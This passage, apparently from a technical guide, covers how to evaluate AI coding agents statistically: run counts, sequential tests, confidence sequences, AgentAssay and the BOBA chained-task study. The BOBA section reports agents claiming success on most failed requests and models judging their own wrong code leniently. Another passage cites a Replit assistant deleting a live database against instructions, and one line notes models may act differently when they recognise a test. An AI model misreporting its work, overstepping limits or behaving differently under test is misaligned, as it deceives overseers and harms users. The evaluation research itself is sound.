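n = 2 × 7.85 × (σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the overall score from one pass to the next. The power calculation sets σ to 1.5 points, the median in the paper's experiments, and uses 80% power, a 5% significance level and an unpaired test that assumes normally distributed scores. The scores passed a normality test in 11 of 12 cases, but this is weak support for the assumption because each case had only ten scores.

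The number of passes needed depends strongly on σ. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 passes at the lowest observed σ, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points. A smaller benchmark also needs more passes. With 50 similar tasks, σ would be about √10 times as large, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 88 passes, or roughly the same total number of runs as on the larger benchmark.

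These estimates apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Every pass uses the same tasks, so the variation between passes doesn't include the variation from choosing different tasks. With the variances in the table above, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks would not give 80% power to detect a 2-point difference on similar tasks in general. Nine runs per task can show that one agent is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but not whether it is better at fixing Python bugs in general.

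### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard lets readers compare every agent with every other. Twenty-six agents form 325 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 16 false differences on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that the chance of one or more false differences stays below 5%. Holm's version is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies it to predictions of agents' results and states how many comparisons each correction covers, from 2 to 12. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. A team that chooses a single comparison beforehand and registers it in its plan needs no correction.

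A 2026 reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to all 325 pairs of agents. It covered 52,104 runs on 89 tasks, with at least five runs per task for each agent. The analysis weighted every task equally and used a bootstrap over tasks. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide.

The tests found no significant difference for 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which have similar scores because the ranking sorts agents by score. Agents ranked 5th to 13th, for example, scored between 62% and 67%. Ranking one place higher is therefore a poor reason to choose an agent, but the leaderboard still has some value because the tests separated 77% of all pairs. Zhou and colleagues likewise could not separate 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026)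 reports that five, or perhaps six, of the nine neighbouring pairs in a top ten remained unresolved even with 12,032 questions.

The reanalysis called the 23% "statistically equivalent", but its tests can't establish that. A nonsignificant result shows only that zero is a plausible difference, and a difference of several points may be equally plausible. To show equivalence, the analyst has to choose the largest difference that would not matter, say 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies between −3 and 3.

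With 89 tasks, five runs per task and the variances used above, that interval extends about 5.4 points either side of the observed difference, so even two agents with identical scores would fail the test. Increasing the number of runs per task without limit would reduce the 5.4 points to 4.2, which is still more than the 3 points allowed. On these assumptions, the benchmark can't show that any two agents are within 3 points of each other on tasks like these.

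The reanalysis also found that the same model's score varied with the harness, by 15 points across four harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 4 points across four for Gemini 3 Pro. It concluded that choosing a harness matters more than choosing between the top models. The harness clearly can matter, but the comparison is uneven because it sets the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses, which chance tends to widen, against the gap between models ranked next to each other, which sorting makes small.

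A published margin of error may apply only to the tasks tested. In mid-2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% ± 2.0, from five runs per task. If the benchmark still has 89 tasks and the intraclass correlation is about 0.6, a 95% interval would be about ±2.2 points for those tasks alone and about ±6.4 points for similar tasks in general.

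## From runs to a verdict

With 17 passes in 20 runs, the Wilson interval for the agent's success rate runs from 64.0% to 94.8%. To decide whether to use the agent, the team also needs to choose the lowest success rate it would accept and a rule for comparing the interval with that threshold.

The team's sample plan left out the interval and required 90% of the runs to pass. Such a rule always gives an answer, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% passes at least 18 of 20 runs 21% of the time.

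### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A three-valued rule allows for the uncertainty:

- **Pass** if the lower end of the interval is at or above the threshold.
- **Fail** if the upper end is below the threshold.
- **Inconclusive** in all other cases.

With a threshold of 80%, 17 successes in 20 runs is inconclusive, because 80% lies inside the interval for the agent's true success rate. That rate may be well above or well below the threshold.

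Twenty runs seldom settle the matter at this threshold. Only a perfect 20 out of 20 gives a pass, 12 or fewer give a fail, and everything from 13 to 19 is inconclusive. The chance of each verdict depends on the agent's true success rate:

| True success rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 22.8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
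| 95% | 35.8% | 64.2% | 0.0% |

Wrong verdicts are rare, but even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets an inconclusive result in almost two tests out of three. A passing verdict would take about 28 runs if 95% of them succeeded, but about 246 if 85% did, because 85% is much closer to the threshold.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source testing tool that uses this rule with the Wilson interval. When the tool is used to control releases, a new version of an agent is deployed if it passes, blocked if it fails, and sent to a person for review if the result is inconclusive. A team that deployed after every inconclusive result would deploy the 70% agent in the table 77% of the time.

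AgentAssay also combines the verdicts on several tasks into one verdict for the suite, which passes only if every task passes. This rule is demanding when the suite is long. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 independent tasks, its chance of passing the suite is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### Two errors and the cost of a failure

A verdict can wrongly pass an agent whose success rate is below the threshold, or wrongly fail one that meets it. Factory inspectors, who face the same problem with batches of goods, call the risk of a wrong pass the consumer's risk and the risk of a wrong fail the producer's risk. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard, indexes its plans by both.

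The two errors are rarely equally harmful. After a wrong fail, developers do work by hand that the agent could have done, whereas after a wrong pass they rely on an agent that breaks things more often than they think. The statistician Abraham Wald argued in *Sequential method of sampling for deciding between 2 courses of action* (1945) that the investigator should choose both risks according to what they can tolerate.

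The threshold should also come from costs. Suppose a correct result saves S hours and a wrong one costs C hours to discover and repair. Using the agent saves time on average if p × S is greater than (1 − p) × C, so the break-even success rate is:

p = C / (S + C)

If a correct fix saves one hour and a wrong one costs four, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If the wrong fix corrupts customer records and costs 19 hours, it is 95%. If the tests catch every wrong fix and discarding it takes 15 minutes, an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time already breaks even. The same agent can therefore deserve different verdicts on the same bug in two companies. (Average hours are a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic, and the formula leaves out the cost of running the agent.)

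Jarmak similarly advises anyone comparing two systems to identify the smallest improvement that would change the decision and write it down before seeing the results. She also bases the number of repeated runs partly on the consequences of one failed run in production.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a developer runs it up to three times, stopping at the first pass. The developer gets a pass in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases. That is the agent's pass@3, but its success rate on a single run is still 50%.

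Developers can also restart a whole test when it fails. If they can restart a failed 20-run test up to twice, the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 80% meets the 90% pass mark rises from 21% to 50%.

Recomputing the interval after every run is a less obvious version. Suppose the team uses the three-valued rule with a threshold of 80% and stops only when the verdict is a pass. It would stop at 16 passes in 16 runs, 24 in 25, 31 in 33, 37 in 40 or 43 in 47. If the team had chosen one of these points in advance, an agent with a true rate of 80% or just below would have less than a 3% chance of getting a pass verdict there. Its chance of getting one at any of the five points is 7.0%, and that chance keeps growing if the team continues.

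Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect in 1969, in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*. For normally distributed data, the chance that a test at the 5% level raises at least one false alarm grows with the number of equally spaced looks:

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

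With unlimited looks at the data, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. The test measures the observed average's distance from the true value in standard errors. Both the distance and the standard error tend to shrink as data accumulate, so their ratio keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit, including 1.96. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls choosing the sample size by peeking at the data a well-known form of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result).

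Some Bayesian statisticians reject this objection. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a Bayesian stopping method for language-model evaluations, relies on the principle that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data. After 17 passes in 20 runs, a uniform prior gives the same Beta(18, 4) posterior whether the team planned 20 runs or stopped there on a whim.

That is correct, but it doesn't limit how often a particular agent wrongly passes. Suppose the team starts from a uniform prior and stops when the posterior probability that the success rate is above 80% reaches at least 97.5%. This rule first gives a pass at the same five counts, so the 80% agent again has a 7.0% chance of passing within 47 runs. The 97.5% holds on average over many agents whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A team testing one agent may prefer a limit that holds whatever the true rate is.

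*Knowing When to Stop* recommends ending the trials once the estimate is precise enough, which is safer than ending them once it is favourable. A team can also plan to stop early if the results already support a verdict, provided the statistical method accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test designed for checking after every observation. The team chooses one success rate that is clearly too low and one that is clearly good enough, here 80% and 95%. The threshold in the last example is now the rate the team wants to reject. After each run, the team calculates how probable the results so far would be under each rate, and uses the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities as a running score.

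A pass is more probable at a 95% success rate than at 80%, so it raises the score by ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.172. A failure changes the score by ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.386, which offsets about eight passes.

With both error rates set at 5%, the team accepts the agent when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 and rejects it when the score reaches −2.944. Otherwise, it continues. For the import example, this works out as follows:

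| Results so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 straight passes | 2.92 | Continue |
| 18 straight passes | 3.09 | Accept |
| 2 straight failures | −2.77 | Continue |
| 3 straight failures | −4.16 | Reject |
| 17 passes and 3 failures | −1.24 | Usually continue |

The result in the last case depends on the order of the runs. If all three failures come in the first ten runs, as they do in about one in ten orderings, the score has already fallen below −2.944 and the team has rejected the agent. In the other orderings, the team is still undecided after 20 runs. It would accept the agent after 25 more passes in a row or reject it after two failures in a row.

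The test saves runs because it stops early when the results are clear. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 50 to meet the same two error rates, and it accepts the agent if at least 45 pass. Wald's approximations give an average of about 28 runs for an agent with a true rate of 95% and about 19 for one at 80%. These averages are slightly too low because they ignore how far the score overshoots a boundary. The error rates are also approximate, but neither can exceed 5.3%.

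The 5% limits hold only for agents whose true rates are at or outside the two chosen rates. By Wald's approximation, the test accepts an agent with a true rate of 85% about one time in five. The test also takes longest near 89%, where the effects of passes and failures on the score cancel out on average. A team should therefore set a maximum number of runs in its plan and report an inconclusive result if it reaches that number without a verdict.

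### Intervals that allow any stopping time

Wald's test gives a decision between two rates but no useful range for the true rate. A confidence sequence gives such a range after every run. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, in *Confidence sequences for mean, variance, and median*.

A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval guarantees that chance only at one sample size chosen beforehand. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team can therefore stop for any reason, including that it likes the result, or continue past the planned end. *Universal Inference* (2019) adds that the guarantee also covers times chosen afterwards, so the team may look back over 60 runs and report the interval from run 37.

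One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a candidate success rate, say 80%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at odds that would be fair if the rate were 80%. If the rate is 80%, the gambler's expected money stays at 1 unit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team excludes a candidate rate when the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and the remaining rates form the interval.

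If the gambler spreads the initial stake evenly over all possible success rates, the amount after k passes in n runs has a simple form:

money = 1 / [(n + 1) × P(k passes)]

Here P(k passes) is the binomial probability of the observed count at the candidate rate. The interval includes every rate for which this probability is greater than 0.05/(n + 1). For 17 passes in 20 trials, the threshold is 0.05/21, or 0.0024, and the interval runs from 52.9% to 98.6%. This is about one and a half times as wide as the Wilson interval.

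Howard and colleagues describe several tighter or more general constructions and report that one of them stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. Even a moderate increase in width can require many more runs. With the formula above and a threshold of 80%, the team needs 29 straight passes for a pass verdict. If 95% of runs pass, it needs about 60 runs, compared with 28 for an ordinary interval. If 85% pass, it needs about 770, compared with 246.

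A team that can fix its number of runs in advance should use an ordinary interval. If the decision is between two specified success rates, Wald's sequential test needs fewer runs on average. A confidence sequence is wider, but that is worth accepting when nobody knows how long testing will continue, for example when results arrive from every nightly build.

#### Choosing among many versions

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) applies confidence sequences to programs that improve themselves. In each round, such a program generates several edited versions of itself, and a method called BranchCert decides whether to keep one. It returns one of three verdicts: a specific version is accepted, none is good enough, or the budget ran out before a decision. BranchCert measures the current program's score on each task once and reuses it in every comparison.

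In six recorded series of rounds in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert reached a correct verdict in every round using an average of 19.4% of the possible scores. A method based on the best and worst possible values of the unused scores needed 39.9%.

BranchCert's guarantee covers a fixed table with one recorded result for each version on each task, not how those results would change if the agents ran again. A team could use BranchCert to find the version with better recorded scores without running every version on every task, but it would still need repeated runs to estimate how reliably that version succeeds.

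BranchCert also divides one overall error rate among all the rounds, much as the Bonferroni correction does among comparisons. Without such a limit, a team that tests 20 inadequate versions in turn, each with a 5% chance of a wrong pass, has a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

### AgentAssay's runs and savings

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, published in March 2026, combines the three-valued rule with Wald's test and several ways of reducing cost. It is mainly for regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent has made it worse. The experiments covered five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). The 7,605 runs cost $227 in total.

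In Bhardwaj's main result, Wald's sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, with the same error rates. But every run in this comparison passed, so there was no drop in the success rate to detect, and the result shows only how quickly the test approves an agent that never fails. A sequential test always stops at the same point if every run passes, which is why Bhardwaj reports 22 runs with no variation.

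Agents that sometimes fail take more runs to judge. In a worked example, Bhardwaj tests a success rate of 90% against 80% and expects to need 52 runs if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. The second number appears to be a mistake, because the paper's formula gives about 54. With the corrected figure, Wald's test would still save roughly half of the runs in both cases.

AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as how many steps it takes and which tools it uses. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for tests of the success rate. Without a known change in the agent, there is no way to tell those detections from false alarms, and experiments with deliberately weakened agents were still in preparation. A change in behaviour is also not necessarily a failure, since an agent can take more steps and still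 fix the bug.

The largest claimed saving is 100%, from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. This can work for questions about the recorded version but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version is worse, because no recordings of that version exist.

#### How many runs a 10-point drop needs

Bhardwaj states that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the drop. The number is right for one version tested against a fixed success rate of 90%:

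n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 101

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 1.282 from the 90% chance of detection. But a regression test normally compares two versions, and the old version's success rate is also an estimate. Both then contribute uncertainty, and the paper's own formula for this case gives a much larger number:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs of each version

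With only 100 runs of each version, the chance of catching the drop falls from 90% to about 63%. Bhardwaj budgets 5,000 runs for a suite of 50 tasks, but the comparison would take about 10,700 runs of the new version, plus as many of the old one if the team has no stored results.

For routine use, the paper recommends at most 30 runs per task and calls this adequate for detecting drops of 15 percentage points or more. But even against a fixed baseline of 90%, an exact test with 30 runs would detect a drop to 75% only about two times in three. Comparing two versions with 30 runs each would detect the same drop less than half the time.

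The regression rule also misses about half of true 10-point drops when 10 points is the drop the team wants to detect. The paper gives a detection rate of 90%. The rule reports a fail only if the observed drop is both statistically significant and at least 10 points, and when the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop is smaller about half the time, however many runs the team makes. A team could fix this by requiring an observed drop of only 5 points in a test designed to detect 10. With 214 runs of each version, the rule would then catch a true 10-point drop about 90% of the time.

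#### Whether the guarantee survives the Wilson interval

Bhardwaj proves that when the true success rate is below the threshold, the chance of a pass is at most 5%. The proof uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose coverage is guaranteed, but the tool uses the Wilson interval, whose coverage is only approximate. The paper says the two have similar coverage.

The proof doesn't apply to the Wilson rule, but with a fixed number of runs, the rule still keeps the chance of a wrong pass well below 5% at the thresholds a team is likely to use (80% or more).

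The paper also sets a 5% limit on wrong fails, which the Wilson interval can exceed. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the team makes 20 runs. The Wilson interval for 17 passes ends at 94.8%, so the verdict is a fail. But an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% gets 17 or fewer passes in 7.5% of such tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 17 passes extends to 96.8%, which makes the result inconclusive and lowers the chance of a wrong fail to 1.6%. A team that wants the stated guarantee should use Clopper-Pearson for the verdict, especially at a high threshold.

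Neither interval's guarantee holds if the team adds runs until it likes the result. Bhardwaj illustrates the rule with an agent that passes 90% of its runs against a threshold of 85%. The verdict is inconclusive at 50 runs and at 100, and becomes a pass at 200. These verdicts are correct if each comes from a separate test with a fixed number of runs. A team that started with 50 runs and extended the test twice would have checked the results three times, and would need a method that accounts for the repeated checks.

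One of AgentAssay's cost-saving methods adds a further risk. It uses earlier results to set the starting score in Wald's test, which saves runs if the agent hasn't changed much. Bhardwaj calculates that if those results come from a version that behaves differently, a 5% error rate could rise to 37% in the worst case. Since a regression test checks whether the new version behaves differently, a team should start the score at zero when the verdict matters.

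## What test results say about later use

The verdict on the import bug describes past runs. A team that uses it to plan next month's work assumes that later runs will have similar tasks, starting code, model and harness versions, checks and working conditions. The 20 runs can't show whether this is true, because they all had the same bug, code, versions and checker.

Test failures predict later failures only if the test cases are statistically representative of later use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, long before coding agents existed. Their example is operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Nobody then knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

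Earlier results show how much a single difference between testing and later use can matter. The flight-delay programs kept only a third of their gain on the next year's flights, and project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

### When each task builds on the last

Each test run starts from clean code, but an agent in regular use often starts from code that it changed the day before. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon in November 2026, measures the effect of this difference. It uses 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests that developers added at that point in the project's history.

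The agent receives the requests one at a time. Each request opens a new conversation, and the agent works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests then check the code against the new request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed. Ten models in the same simple harness attempted every chain eight times.

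| What has to pass | Average of the ten agents |
|---|---|
| One request, taken on its own | 95% |
| All tests on the final code, after request 20 | 51% |
| Every request at its own step, with nothing broken along the way | 39% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with final code that passed all tests in 67% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39%.

An agent that completes each request with probability 0.95 completes 20 consecutive requests with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is close to the 39% in the last row. Cuadron and Gupta also did the calculation separately for each agent, using the rate at which its first failures occurred. The predictions were only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points above the observed shares of flawless chains.

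Simple compounding does not fit the 51% because that figure depends only on the final code, and an agent can break something at request 6 and repair it at request 8. In the first attempts, 1,697 chains broke at some point, and 360 of those passed every test at the end. Most damage lasted, though, because the agents fixed few of the test failures.

The averages also poorly predict results on a particular project. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 46 chains, and none completed any of another 44. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into each group.

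Compounding also magnifies uncertainty. If each request in a chain of 20 had a success rate within the import team's interval of 64.0% to 94.8%, the chance that all 20 would succeed could be anywhere from 0.01% to 34%.

#### Correct code and broken code

When the earlier requests had all passed their tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code, with an average difference of 1 percentage point. Working on AI-written code therefore does not by itself explain the agents' failures.

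Undetected failures did much more damage. After one, five models failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed. Some of this gap arises because hard requests tend to come together. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore ran the same next requests from the developers' correct code:

| Model | Next request failed, starting from correct code | Next request failed, after an undetected failure |
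|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but those for the other two are too large for that.

In 44% of chains with a failure, the first failure broke something that had worked before, usually the agent's own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (markers that turn a function into a command) to a library for command-line programs, and the next request was to make them work in combination. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two of the three no longer created a command when used alone.

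A checker that tested only the new request would have accepted that change, and the same is true of 38.5% of all first failures. A team that gives an agent a series of tasks should therefore add each task's tests to the checker for the next one.

Checker errors caused some of the failures. A model re-examined 1,733 doubtful cases among the 4,787 failures in the first attempts and attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Such errors also compound over a series of requests. A checker that wrongly fails 1% of correct results would fail 18% of flawless 20-request chains. The projects are also public, and many are small. Given the first 40% of a sampled code change, Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest almost exactly 19% of the time. It did not do measurably better on projects it had memorised, but there are too few data to rule out a sizeable effect.

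### Whether the agent notices

A false claim of success does more harm in a chain of tasks, because nobody repairs faulty work that the agent has reported as finished. Cuadron and Gupta examined the closing messages of 300 failed and 300 successful requests from earlier runs of five models. The agents claimed success in 79.3% of the failed requests and 69.7% of the successful ones.

The claims therefore carried almost no information. In the main experiment, 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure. If the claim rates were the same there, the chance of a failure after reading a success claim would be:

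(0.086 × 0.793) / (0.086 × 0.793 + 0.914 × 0.697) = 9.7%

The claim doesn't really make failure more likely. Most of the difference comes from Fable 5, which often finished successful work without claiming anything.

The agents' own tests did little to predict whether a submission would pass the hidden tests. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions whose last local run had passed still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

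Reviewing the finished code didn't solve the problem either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The models were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They were more lenient with their own code, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

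For the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, the difference s − f from the correction formula is only 0.15. These cases were hard because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already failed to catch the error, but a team would want a reviewer for exactly such cases.

#### One message from outside

In another experiment, if the code failed hidden tests after a request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no explanation. It then had one chance to repair the code before the next request. With these messages, the share of chains whose final code passed rose from 51% to 59%.

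The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, so the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

Opus 5.5 repaired more of its failures when the feedback was more specific. It repaired 44.5% after a single message that listed the failing tests, compared with 16.8% after one message that didn't list them and 28.8% after four. In a separate experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of feedback.

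A developer could send the same kind of message after trying out each new feature. The developer would miss some faults that the hidden tests caught, which would reduce the gain, but could describe the others in more detail. The best time to check is before the next request, because agents that had repaired a failure by then did about as well on that request as agents that had never failed.

### What a success rate leaves out

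Even without a chain, later runs differ from test runs in small ways. For example, a colleague may word the request differently, or a tool may time out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times.

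| Dimension | What it covers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, actions and cost when a task is repeated | Outcomes still vary for all the models |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats or a reworded request | Most models cope with faults and formats, but rewording still hurts many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence has become more accurate, but it doesn't reliably separate successes from failures |
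| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p̂ − 1)². It equals 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. The import bug scores 0.49 with 17 passes in 20 runs, and would score the same with 3. By design, the score doesn't measure how capable the agent is, so it is useful only alongside the success rate. It is also too high when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

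An agent's predictability depends on whether its confidence matches its success rate and whether it is more confident in its successes than in its failures. An agent that succeeds in 85% of its runs and always reports 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Agents have generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on tau-bench's customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA's research questions.

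A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the agent leaves an import bug unfixed or deletes customer records. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously in the remaining 1%.

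Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, while success rates rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. None of the tasks came from a software project, and each benchmark used only one harness, so the scores themselves may not apply to coding agents.

The team could easily borrow this method by writing five versions of the bug report and running the agent four times on each, instead of 20 times on one version. If the agent passes all four runs with some versions and fails all four with another, the wording probably matters. An interval for bug reports in general would then have to treat the four runs of each version as a cluster.

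### Changes after the test

A provider can change a hosted model without notice, so an agent that passed in March may be running on a different model by June. The team can pin the model version if the provider allows it, but can't inspect what runs on the provider's servers.

Results can change a lot between announced model versions. Opus 5 completed 62% of the BOBA chains, while Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, completed 39%. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 50% and the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 53%, though chance could explain that difference.

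Changing the harness can affect results as much. On a subset of 58 chains, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 in the study's simple harness but only 15 in Codex CLI.

The environment changes too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases move, data formats change and tool libraries are updated. They recommend repeating tests over time because reliability may decline without any visible sign.

The import team could keep the original code and checker and repeat its 20 runs every month. Suppose another team did this with an agent that had a 95% success rate, and treated four or more failures as a warning. If the rate stayed at 95%, each monthly test would have a 1.6% chance of giving a false warning. If the rate dropped to 80%, each test would have a 59% chance of detecting the drop. Over a year of monthly tests at the original rate, the chance of at least one false warning is about 17%, so the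 team should do more runs after a warning before abandoning the agent.

Such a test detects only changes that affect the chosen bug. A few runs on each of several bugs would cover more. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and repeating the test can't reveal this if every run has the same recognisable features.

### Very high reliability

Establishing very high reliability takes an impractical number of test runs, even if nothing changes and every later task resembles the tests. For a 90% chance of completing 20 requests without a failure, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 569 passes in a row, compared with 299 for a 99% rate and 2,995 for 99.9%.

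Safety engineers work with far stricter targets. The best-known one for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a period of perfect operation contributes to such a claim. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

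t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore one half. An observer would have to watch the system for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of seeing a billion more.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's runs. With a uniform prior, if an agent passes all of its first n runs, the chance that it passes all of the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After passing 20 out of 20 runs, it has a 50% chance of passing all of the next 21.

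In 1993, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

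Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement in failure rate doesn't save enough time. In one example, testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program's forecast failure rate met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Coding agents are similar in that they can be tested faster than they are used. An agent that updates a project every night makes 2,995 runs in about eight years, but a team with enough money could do that many in parallel within days. But those runs would all use one week's version of the model and the project, so they would provide little evidence about the agent's performance in later years.

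#### Evidence besides testing

Littlewood and Strigini accept in principle that failure-free testing could support a stronger claim if there were already good reasons to trust the system, but they ask where that prior confidence comes from. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, or 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. A team that has tested an agent on 50 similar bugs has useful evidence about the next bug, but not enough to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

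Redundancy is another possible answer. If two agents each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program improved reliability much less than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't confirm independence at the very low failure rates where it matters.

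Different coding agents' failures are also correlated. When two agents both failed somewhere in a BOBA chain, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were independent. A second agent may still help, but a team has to measure how often the two fail together instead of multiplying their failure rates.

A mathematical proof requires no sampling, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description is wrong or incomplete, the program can still fail in use.

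Some people also object that the argument's conclusion is too broad. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. What a team can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the team can do.

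They add that faster computers have made much more testing possible, which shifts the doubt to the procedure that judges the results. If there is a 1% chance that a team's checker can't detect a certain kind of failure, more passes from the same checker won't rule that out.

The remaining evidence comes from using the software. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) considered it still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with less demanding requirements, so that people decide openly how much early risk to accept.

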